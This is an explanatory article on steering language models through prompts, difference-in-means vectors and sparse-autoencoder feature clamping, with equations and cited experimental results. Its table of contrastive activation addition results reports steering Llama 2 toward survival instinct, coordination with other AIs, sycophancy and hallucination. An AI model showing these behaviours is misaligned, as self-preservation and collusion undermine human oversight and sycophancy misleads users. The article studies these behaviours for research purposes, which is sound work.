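# Steering language models toward a concept: prompts, difference-in-means vectors and sparse-autoencoder features

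## What steering means, and how a prompt does it

Steering a language model means changing what it writes, as it writes, toward or away from a chosen concept. The concept may be a topic such as baseball, a tone such as cheerfulness, or a habit such as flattering the user. The usual way to steer is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as a request to bring baseball into the answers. Researchers have also built methods that leave the prompt alone and change the model's internal numbers while it runs. One method adds a vector computed from example texts. Another fixes the value of a single "feature" identified in those numbers by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. People want these internal methods for finer control than words allow and for some insight into how a model represents a concept. Researchers have disputed since early 2025 whether these methods steer as well as a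 plain instruction.

Definitions of steering vary. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an intervention on a model's internal activations, usually by adding a fixed vector. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) also includes instructions and examples in the prompt, provided the model's weights don't change. The broader definition suits a comparison better because it allows prompts and vectors to be tested on the same task.

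### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation runs through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models that steering researchers mostly use. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, typically a few thousand long, called the token's activation at that layer.

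A layer adds to the activation it receives and leaves the old content in place. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the step from layer $\ell$ to the next, for token $i$, as

$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Attn, the attention step, gathers information from other tokens. MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Because both only add to the activation, it acts as a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. A vector added at layer 10 is still available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

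Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, which is what the subscript $1{:}i$ means. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with sentences that begin with "The bar". The activation at "bar" cannot reflect whether the sentence goes on to mention closing times or metal, because those words come later. This restriction saves computation, since the model need not recompute old tokens as the text grows. It also means that early text can influence everything after it, which prompting depends on.

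Someone who wants different output can change the model's input, its weights or its activations. The weights are the learned numbers inside the attention and MLP steps, and they are the same for every request. Finetuning changes them through further training, which affects every later request to that copy of the model. Heyman and Vandeputte object that finetuning is expensive, typically takes a lot of human-annotated data, and can accidentally undo earlier safety training. Activations differ for each token of each request and disappear when the run ends. Editing them requires software access to the running model, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and the operator can stop at any time. A prompt directly changes only the input, and the activations change as a result.

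### The assumption that concepts are directions

Adding a vector to an activation makes sense only if directions in activation space mean something. An activation of 3,000 numbers is a point in a space of 3,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern of rises and falls across the numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that many concepts correspond to such directions. On that assumption one can write an activation, as Zhu and Zhu do, as

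$$h_i = \sum_c \beta_{i,c}\, r_c + \epsilon_i,$$

where $r_c$ is the direction for concept $c$, $\beta_{i,c}$ is how strongly that concept is present at token $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is everything else. Steering toward baseball then means raising the baseball coefficient and leaving the rest alone. What the coefficient measures depends on the concept. For an entity, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it is best understood as how much the input brings that entity to the fore for predicting the next token.

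*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2013 finding that, in one network's word vectors, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". The survey also describes cases that complicate the idea. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, a linear readout recovers the board with 62 to 75 percent accuracy when it classifies pieces as black or white, and 99 percent when it classifies them as "mine" or "yours", so the result can depend on how the researcher defines the concept. Some concepts have a different shape. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and several models place numbers on a spiral. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, the relation between a country and its capital is linear but the relation between a company and its chief executive is not, apparently because countries and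 their capitals appear together far more often in the training text.

The claim that every concept is a direction therefore looks false. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for these models, while accepting abundant evidence that directions approximate some concepts over a useful range. No counterexample can refute the weaker claim that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset. They also insist on distinguishing whether a concept can be read from the activations along some direction from whether the model uses that direction to produce its output, which is an important distinction for steering. They list dozens of papers that invoke the hypothesis to justify linear tools, including steering vectors and sparse autoencoders.

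Theorists have also divided the hypothesis into more specific claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model stores features linearly from the claim that later computation can read them out linearly, and shows that even if both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The directions of so many features cannot all be perpendicular, so pushing an activation along one direction also moves it a little along others. An operator who steers toward baseball may therefore also get some concepts with nearby directions.

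Steering vectors and autoencoder features thus rest on a working assumption that holds well for some concepts and badly for others. Researchers have not settled why adding a vector works when it does. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes this gap and proposes an explanation.

### How an instruction reaches later tokens

Prompting doesn't require the user to make that assumption. Suppose the prompt reads "Always bring baseball into your answers", followed by the question "How can I save more money each month?" The instruction becomes tokens, those tokens have activations at every layer, and every later token can attend to them.

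Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head works the same way. The token that is doing the reading produces a query $q$. Every token $j$ that it can see offers a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. With $d_k$ for the length of the keys, the head's output is

$$o(q) = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

a weighted average of the values in which a better match between query and key earns a larger weight. The baseball instruction puts new terms into both sums. A token whose query matches the instruction's keys takes a lot from it, and a token whose query does not match takes next to nothing. This happens again in every head, at every layer, for each token the model writes.

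Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a steering prompt changes a model's activations. They took responses that the model had written under the prompt, ran the same responses through the model without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The difference is the prompt's contribution at each token, in the same form as a steering vector. At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, with a prompt that asked for sycophancy, the contribution was strong at some tokens and very weak at others. They describe prompting as activation steering that the model carries out itself. By contrast, a vector added at constant strength is applied equally at every token, whether it is a comma or a word where the concept belongs.

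Zhu and Zhu derive the same connection algebraically. For a single attention head with the surrounding activations fixed, they prove that shifting one existing token's activation can produce exactly the same output as adding a prompt token, as long as some change to the activation can alter the token's key without altering its value. The shift changes both how much attention the token draws and what it passes on. But the match is exact only for a limited family of reading tokens. The possible error grows with distance from that family, and longer prompts tend to shrink it. Zhu and Zhu make no claim about a whole model, and their result gives little reason to expect that one constant vector could replace a paragraph of instructions across dozens of layers.

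Attention makes the instruction available to the model but doesn't ensure that the model follows it. A model that had only learned to continue text might respond to an instruction by writing more instructions. Instruction tuning, a further round of training on requests paired with good responses, teaches the model to do what it is asked. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can for this reason seem an unfair baseline for internal methods. This objection doesn't matter to someone who just wants baseball in the answer, because the developer has already done that training. It matters more to a researcher who uses steering to test whether a direction or a feature really represents the concept it is labeled with.

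Prompting works through any text box, with no access to the model's internals, and it needs no training data, only a description of the concept. But the prompt takes up context for as long as the steering is to last. One steering prompt that Wu and colleagues print, for "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", runs to about 80 words in front of a 17-word question. The strength of the steering is also hard to adjust precisely. A user can ask for baseball "once" or "constantly", but can't increase the effect by ten percent. Results also depend on wording. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that a prompt that steers consistently can be hard or impossible to write, and that hostile text later in the input may override it.

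### Concept adherence against coherence

If the steering is too weak, the model answers the savings question with ordinary advice about budgets and automatic transfers and doesn't mention baseball. If the strength is about right, the answer might advise hitting steady singles by saving a fixed sum every payday, rather than waiting for one home run. If the steering is too strong, the answer turns into something like "baseball save the baseball baseball". Concept adherence is how clearly the concept appears in the output. Coherence is whether the output is still fluent and still answers the request. Raising the steering factor, the multiplier that sets how strong an intervention is, usually increases concept adherence but reduces coherence.

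Real outputs fail in more varied ways than the invented ones. Wu and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 Google model, to explain natural selection while they steered it toward the enjoyable experiences mentioned above. With a learned direction at a factor of 0.2, the model compared evolution to a playground game, and the language model used as a grader rated the concept absent. At 1.2, it wrote a fluent passage about picnics, laughter and sunshine that never discussed natural selection. A vector trained differently produced strings of disconnected words. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped autoencoder features in a model of the same family. When they turned up a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. When they turned up a feature labelled "training" and asked for a house drawn in text characters, it drew the house using the word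 "hypertrophy".

The Beijing guide reads quite well but ignores the question, while the hypertrophy house tries to address the user's request but is barely intelligible. A coherence measure that checked only fluency or only relevance would pass one of them.

Strong interventions break the text, plausibly because the upper layers learned to read activations within a certain range. A large addition at every token would push the running total out of that range and obscure the other information it held. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "*controlled* damage" to the model. A prompt can also fail, since the model may ignore the instruction or bring up the concept where it doesn't belong, but the model at least computes the resulting activations itself.

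Because steering trades coherence for adherence to the concept, any method with adjustable strength can show high adherence if coherence is ignored. A claim that one method steers better than another is therefore meaningful only if the methods are compared at equal coherence, or each at its own best strength. AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares methods at their best strengths and combines its grades for concept and coherence into one score.

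### What each method requires

| Method | Access | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text input | A description of the concept | No preparation; extra tokens to process in every request |
| Difference-in-means vector | Activations at a chosen layer, to read and to change | Texts with the concept and texts without it | One pass over the examples to average their activations; then one addition per token |
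| Clamped autoencoder feature | Activations at a chosen layer, to read and to change, plus an autoencoder for that model and layer | A large body of unlabelled text for training the autoencoder, then a label for the feature | A large training run for each layer; then a small correction per token |

A difference-in-means vector needs little data. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, and had a commercial language model write the ones with it for well under a cent. An autoencoder is far more expensive to train, but one training run yields a dictionary of thousands of features (131,000 in some of those published for Gemma 2), and an operator can skip that run by downloading a published autoencoder. Training one also requires no list of concepts in advance. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, whereas a vector's concept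 is already known because a person chose the examples.

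## Difference-in-means vectors, 2022 to 2024

A difference-in-means vector (DiffMean) is the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average activation on texts that don't. The calculation is older than its use on language models. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) applied it to photographs of faces, using a network that turned each photograph into a list of numbers. The researchers averaged the lists for faces with a given attribute, such as bangs, and subtracted the average for faces without it. When they added the result to the list for a new face and converted the sum back into an image, the face had bangs that matched its own hair in color and texture.

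### From faces to sentences

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tried similar arithmetic on the smallest version of GPT-2. For each sentence, they used gradient descent to find a vector that would make the model write exactly that sentence. The search succeeded almost perfectly when they added the vector in the middle of the network, at layer 6 or 7 of 12, and failed at either end. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive Yelp reviews and for 100 negative ones, and used the difference between the two averages to flip the sentiment of new sentences. At strength 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". In the other direction, the same strength turned praise for a taste into repetitive text about bitterness, and only strength 2 produced a coherent sentence, "the taste is unpleasant".

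That method needed a separate optimization for every sentence. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) instead computed a vector directly from the model's activations. They ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and added a multiple of the difference while the model read a new prompt. With a wedding vector added at the most effective layer, more than 90 percent of GPT-2-XL's outputs contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without it.

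Turner and colleagues also argued that vectors might produce outputs that prompts can't. If a model was trained on eloquent prose and mathematical prose but never on text that was both, it would give eloquent mathematics a low probability whatever the prompt. Adding two vectors together might still produce it. As evidence against prompting, they reused an earlier paper's result in which a prompt meant to make the model OPT less toxic raised its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200, while their vector lowered it to 0.112. OPT had no instruction tuning, so this was a weak test of prompting.

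A vector from one pair of prompts contains every difference between them. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark instead averaged over many examples in *The Geometry of Truth*, as did Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which later papers often cite as Rimsky et al.

### The calculation

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect texts with the concept and texts without it, as alike as possible in every other respect.
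2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average each set and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Divide the difference by its own length, which leaves a vector of length 1.
5. While the model writes, add that vector times a chosen strength to the activation at each token, at the same layer.

With $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ for the two averages and $\alpha$ for the strength,

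$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad u = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha u.$$

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. Two texts with the concept give $(3,6)$ and $(5,4)$, which average to $(4,5)$. Two texts without it give $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$, which average to $(1,1)$. The difference is $(3,4)$, its length is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, and the unit vector is $(0.6,0.8)$. If the model is now writing about something else and the activation at the current token is $(2,0)$, the operator at strength 10 adds $(6,8)$ and gets $(8,8)$.

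The dot product with the unit vector measures how far an activation lies along the concept direction. It is 1.4 for the average text without the concept and 6.4 for the average text with it. The token started at 1.2 and ended at 11.2, far beyond either example of the concept. A strength of 5 would have moved it to $(5,4)$, one of those examples. The same addition moves a token that starts at $(4,5)$ to 16.4 along the direction. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes the method for ignoring how much of a behavior is already present, which means the strength alone doesn't determine how the steered model will behave.

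The subtraction isolates a concept only under a condition. Averaging the linear representation hypothesis's sum, $h = \sum_c \beta_c r_c + \epsilon$, over each set of texts and subtracting gives, with bars for the averages,

$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = \sum_c \left(\bar\beta_c^{+} - \bar\beta_c^{-}\right) r_c + \left(\bar\epsilon^{+} - \bar\epsilon^{-}\right).$$

Subtracting the means cancels any property that is equally strong on average in both sets, and random noise shrinks as the number of texts grows. Any property besides the target concept that is more common in one set stays in the vector, and more examples of the same kind won't remove it.

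### Layer, position and strength

Researchers mostly choose the layer by testing every one. Panickssery and colleagues found that layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one, for nearly every behavior they tested. In the smaller model, activations for refusing and complying answers overlapped at layer 9 and separated at layer 10. A vector computed at layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and worked better at some earlier ones, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the information by then. The best layer can change with the model and the method. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector, made from a single pair of prompts, worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL.

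Researchers have to choose which tokens to read activations from and which tokens to add the vector to. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reads only the last token, because attention has let that token draw on everything before it. Marks and Tegmark read the punctuation at the end of each statement, after finding, by swapping activations between prompts, that information about the whole statement collects there. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues average over every token of every example. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They suspect that steering a smaller, better-chosen set of tokens would allow stronger steering before the text degrades.

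Dividing each vector by its length makes strengths comparable between concepts, but not between layers. Activations generally grow exponentially in length through the network, so an addition that has a large effect in an early layer may have little effect in a late one. Panickssery and colleagues equalized the lengths of their vectors across behaviors but not across layers, and searched for the best layer using a single multiplier, which they acknowledge could have skewed the result. Wu and colleagues instead scale the addition to the concept's largest value along the vector in a set of evaluation texts, then pick the best multiple for each concept.

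### Why the best separator need not steer best

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies an activation by a learned vector and uses the result to decide whether a concept is present. Marks and Tegmark explain why this vector may be the wrong one for steering, even though it is trained to separate the two sets of texts.

Keep the means $(4,5)$ and $(1,1)$ from the example, but imagine a larger sample in which formal texts have a higher first number than informal ones. Formal and informal texts are equally common in both sets, so formality cancels and the mean difference is still $(3,4)$. For a classifier, however, the first number is now unreliable. If it varies with variance 9 within each set and the second number with variance 1, the best separating direction is

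$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-) = \left(\tfrac{3}{9}, \tfrac{4}{1}\right) \approx (0.33,\ 4),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, arrives at this direction given unlimited data and equal spread in both sets.

The probe's direction is nearly vertical. Adding $(0,4)$ to the average text without the concept gives $(1,5)$, which the probe would classify as having the concept. But $(0,4)$ equals $(3,4)-(3,0)$, which is the concept plus a push of three units toward informality. Tilting away from the concept helps the probe classify text because it cancels interference from formality, but steering with the same direction causes an unintended shift toward informality.

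Marks and Tegmark tested the argument with directions trained on true and false statements about cities. They gave Llama 2 models a Spanish word with an English translation, shifted the activations along one of these directions, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE to TRUE or back, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probe direction scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for the reverse, while the mean difference scored 0.77 and 0.90, although the two classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the mean difference scored only slightly higher than the probe for turning false into true (0.58 against 0.55) and lower for the reverse (0.89 against 0.99).

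Marks and Tegmark also tested the mean difference between likely and unlikely text. This vector was poor at separating true statements from false ones across their datasets, yet steering with it still shifted the smaller model's answer from FALSE to TRUE, with a score of 0.70. This may be because true translations also tend to be likely text, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

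Later comparisons mostly favor the mean difference. On the Gemma-2 models of 2024, Wu and colleagues found that the two methods detected concepts equally well but the mean difference was much better at steering. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared them on six behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B. The mean difference did better on three, tied on two and did worse on one. Most of the gaps were small, and with 50 prompts per behavior, a single answer changes the score by two percentage points.

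### What else the examples put into the vector

The face vectors of 2015 already mixed correlated attributes. Heavy make-up and lipstick usually appeared together in the photographs, so subtracting averages could not separate them. Most of the faces with mustaches belonged to men, and adding the "male" vector tended to add a mustache.

The same problem is harder to see in text. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the examples with the concept and took the examples without it from Gemma, the model they were going to steer. A baseball vector made this way captures both baseball and whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's prose from Gemma's. The baseball examples also respond to requests from a genre that suits the concept, while the other examples respond to requests from a mixture of ordinary text, code and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the weakness of steering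 vectors to such irrelevant content and use a sparse autoencoder to filter it out.

Panickssery and colleagues tried to design their examples so that differences unrelated to the behavior would cancel. Their method, contrastive activation addition, uses multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behavior. In one question, the model chooses whether to consent to a change that would make it speak in slang. They give the model each question twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and once with the other letter, and take the difference in activations at that final letter. Because the question is the same both times, its topic, length and style cancel. If the answer that shows the behavior is A as often as B, the effect of the letters should cancel too.

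### Contrastive activation addition against a system prompt

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviors on Llama 2 Chat, with 50 new questions for each. They also wrote system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model to show the behavior. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer that showed the behavior.

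| Behavior | Neither | Vector | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward (preferring rewards now) | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
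| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector alone did better than the prompt alone on four behaviors and worse on three. Combining them did better than either on five. The vector had a slight effect in the wrong direction on sycophancy, and adding it to the prompt slightly reduced the prompt's effect on refusal. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search might have found stronger prompts. The scores cover only the choice between two letters, so they don't measure coherence.

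GPT-4 rated how much of the behavior each written answer showed, on a scale up to 10. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the vector raised corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70 and preference for immediate reward from 1.65 to 4.38. Refusal stayed at 4.62. Both GPT-4 and human readers judged that larger multipliers made the text worse, so the experiments kept to a modest range.

They report little harm to general ability. On two-option questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But guessing would score 0.50, so the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance. The vectors took under five minutes to compute on one GPU, compared with ten minutes on two GPUs for finetuning.

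### The reliability problems of 2024

If a vector moves half the inputs two units in the intended direction and the other half one unit in the opposite direction, an average over 50 questions still shows a shift of half a unit in the intended direction. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input separately. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer showing the behavior minus its raw score for the other answer, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to these differences. The slope is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

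Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the questions had negative slopes. Some behaviors hardly responded to steering. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters, and the words Yes and No, across their examples, but the vectors still worked better when the desired answer was a particular letter, such as B. The letter differed between datasets. This bias accounted for much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Balancing the examples therefore does not guarantee that the vector is unaffected by their format.

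More encouragingly, a dataset that steered well in Llama tended to steer well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so most of the difficulty lies in the behavior or its examples rather than in the particular model. Vectors that worked under the original prompt usually kept working when Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behavior, with correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. They carried over somewhat less well when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behavior more. This link was weak, but it is still a concern because people usually steer a model to make it do something it does not normally do. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions and two models.

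*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, November 2024) broadened the criticism. Tan and Robert Kirk, who co-wrote it, had also worked on the 40-dataset experiment, so the essay is not independent confirmation of that work. It cites an outside finding that steering harmed answers to complex questions, in some cases as much as halving the computation spent on pretraining. It also describes the group's own further work, in which contrastive activation addition was weaker than first reported once the tests included proper baselines and comparable scales. Braun and colleagues objected that researchers tested each new method on its own dataset, often without measuring how much it reduced the quality of the output. They still thought steering might suit particular uses such as refusal, since a small trial would usually show whether a vector works. Wu and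 colleagues cite the essay among their reasons for building AxBench, which tests long written answers and includes prompting among the methods it compares.

Later work confirmed this unreliability and partly explained it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types moved behavior in the intended direction on average, but each often had the opposite effect on individual inputs, and none was clearly best. Rewording the examples is therefore unlikely to fix the problem. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found across 36 datasets that a vector was more likely to work when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two sets of activations were well separated along the line between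 their means.

The two-number example shows why agreement between pairs matters. Two pairs with differences $(2.9,4.1)$ and $(3.1,3.9)$ average to $(3,4)$. So do two pairs with differences $(6,0)$ and $(0,8)$, but neither of those differences points close to that direction. An operator can't distinguish the two cases from the averaged vector alone, but can do so before steering by checking the individual differences.

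## Clamping sparse-autoencoder features, 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from ordinary text, whereas a difference-in-means vector starts from a chosen concept. To steer with an SAE, an operator picks one feature and clamps it, holding its value fixed while the model writes. In May 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and let the public talk to the modified model for a day. Two tests later that year were more systematic and had mixed results.

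### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the few that aren't. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, slightly adapted,

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\, d_j .$$

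Each feature $j$ has an encoder direction, its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which detects the feature in an activation, and a decoder direction, $d_j$, which writes the feature back. Steering uses the decoder direction because, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, the encoder direction has the same weakness for steering as a linear probe.

The function $\sigma$ decides which features count as active. Early SAEs used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Lieberum and colleagues use JumpReLU, which gives each feature $j$ its own learned threshold $\theta_j$:

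$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta_j}(v) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the encoder direction is the unit vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the earlier two-number example, it gives 1.4 on the average text without the concept and 6.4 on the average text with it. With a threshold of 3, JumpReLU outputs 0 for the first and 6.4 for the second. A plain ReLU could output 0 for the first only by subtracting at least 1.4 from every value, which would reduce the second to 5.0 or less. The threshold determines whether the SAE treats a feature as present, without distorting the feature's measured strength.

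Training minimizes a loss with two terms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the active features and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one, so activating another feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Because the count changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, Lieberum and colleagues train the thresholds with an approximate gradient.

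Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used ReLU and an older penalty on the sum of the feature values, which discourages strong activations as well as numerous ones. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

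Neither term of the loss rewards a feature for matching a human concept or for changing the model's output when someone increases its value. Researchers hope that both will follow from sparsity, because a short description of an activation should use the model's own building blocks. They have to check this after training, and the dictionary may lack the concept an operator wants.

### Labels from the text that activates a feature

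The features of a trained SAE are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature's value is highest, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. They can test the description by having a language model use it to predict the feature's values on new passages. Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Opus for 100 random features and 100 random neurons (individual units in the MLP layers of the model being studied). The predictions were significantly more accurate on average for the features than for the neurons.

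Templeton and colleagues also examined four features closely, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activating passages from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). Passages that activated a feature strongly matched its description well, while those that activated it weakly matched less closely. The bridge feature, for example, activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The four features were chosen because their meanings were straightforward, so the ratings are weak evidence about typical features.

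It is harder to measure whether a feature responds every time its concept appears, because this requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. As a basic check, the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

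All these checks concern the input. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could, in principle, respond consistently to something and still have no function in the model. A label based on activating text therefore describes what the feature detects, and may not predict what clamping it will do. Researchers tried to close this gap in 2025.

### Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia

Claude's weights are private, so outsiders couldn't repeat Anthropic's experiments on the same model. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for the openly available Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, each with between about 16,000 and about a million features. Together they have more than 30 million features,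 though many probably overlap.

The Gemma Scope project took more than 20 percent of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which few academic groups could have paid for. Each SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk because this was far cheaper than running the models again.

Lieberum and colleagues trained most of the SAEs on the base models. They also trained some on the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model, but only at three of its 42 layers. Anyone who uses this release to steer the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter model has to assume that features from the base model carry over.

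Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts an interactive version of Gemma Scope. It shows individual features with an automatically generated label and passages that activate them, and users can search the labels for a concept such as coffee. This lets users pick a feature in minutes, but it also makes many steering experiments depend on the quality of the labels. Google later extended the collection to the Gemma 3 models. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 covers the whole family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

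### What clamping adds to the activation

Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature $f$ to a target value $t$ in four steps, which they repeat at every token.

1. Encode the activation $h$ to get the feature values $z$, and decode them to get the reconstruction $\hat h$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat h$.
3. Replace $z_f$ with $t$, leave every other feature value alone, and decode again.
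4. Add $e$ back, and pass the result to the rest of the model.

Because the decoder only adds up features, changing one value changes one term of the sum. The new reconstruction is

$$\hat h' = \hat h + (t - z_f)\,d_f ,$$

and adding the error back gives

$$h' = \hat h' + e = h + (t - z_f)\,d_f .$$

The other features, the decoder's bias and the reconstruction error all cancel. Clamping therefore adds one vector to the original activation, and the encoder is needed only to measure $z_f$, which is used to calculate the size of the addition.

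Without the fourth step, the model would receive $h - e + (t - z_f)\,d_f$, which lacks everything the SAE failed to capture. The model's behavior would change even if the target equaled the feature's existing value.

An alternative is to skip the encoder and add a constant multiple of the decoder direction, $h' = h + \alpha d_f$, as with a difference-in-means vector. With $t$ and $\alpha$ both set to 80 and a decoder direction of length 1, the two methods compare as follows.

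| Feature's value at the token | Shift from clamping to 80 | Shift from adding 80 | Total after clamping | Total after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +80 | +80 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 | +50 | +80 | 80 | 110 |
| 100 | −20 | +80 | 80 | 180 |

When a feature is inactive on a token, clamping it to 80 and adding 80 both raise its activation by 80. When its activation is already 30, clamping raises it by 50 and addition raises it by 80. Clamping can also weaken a concept, because it lowers any activation that was already above 80.

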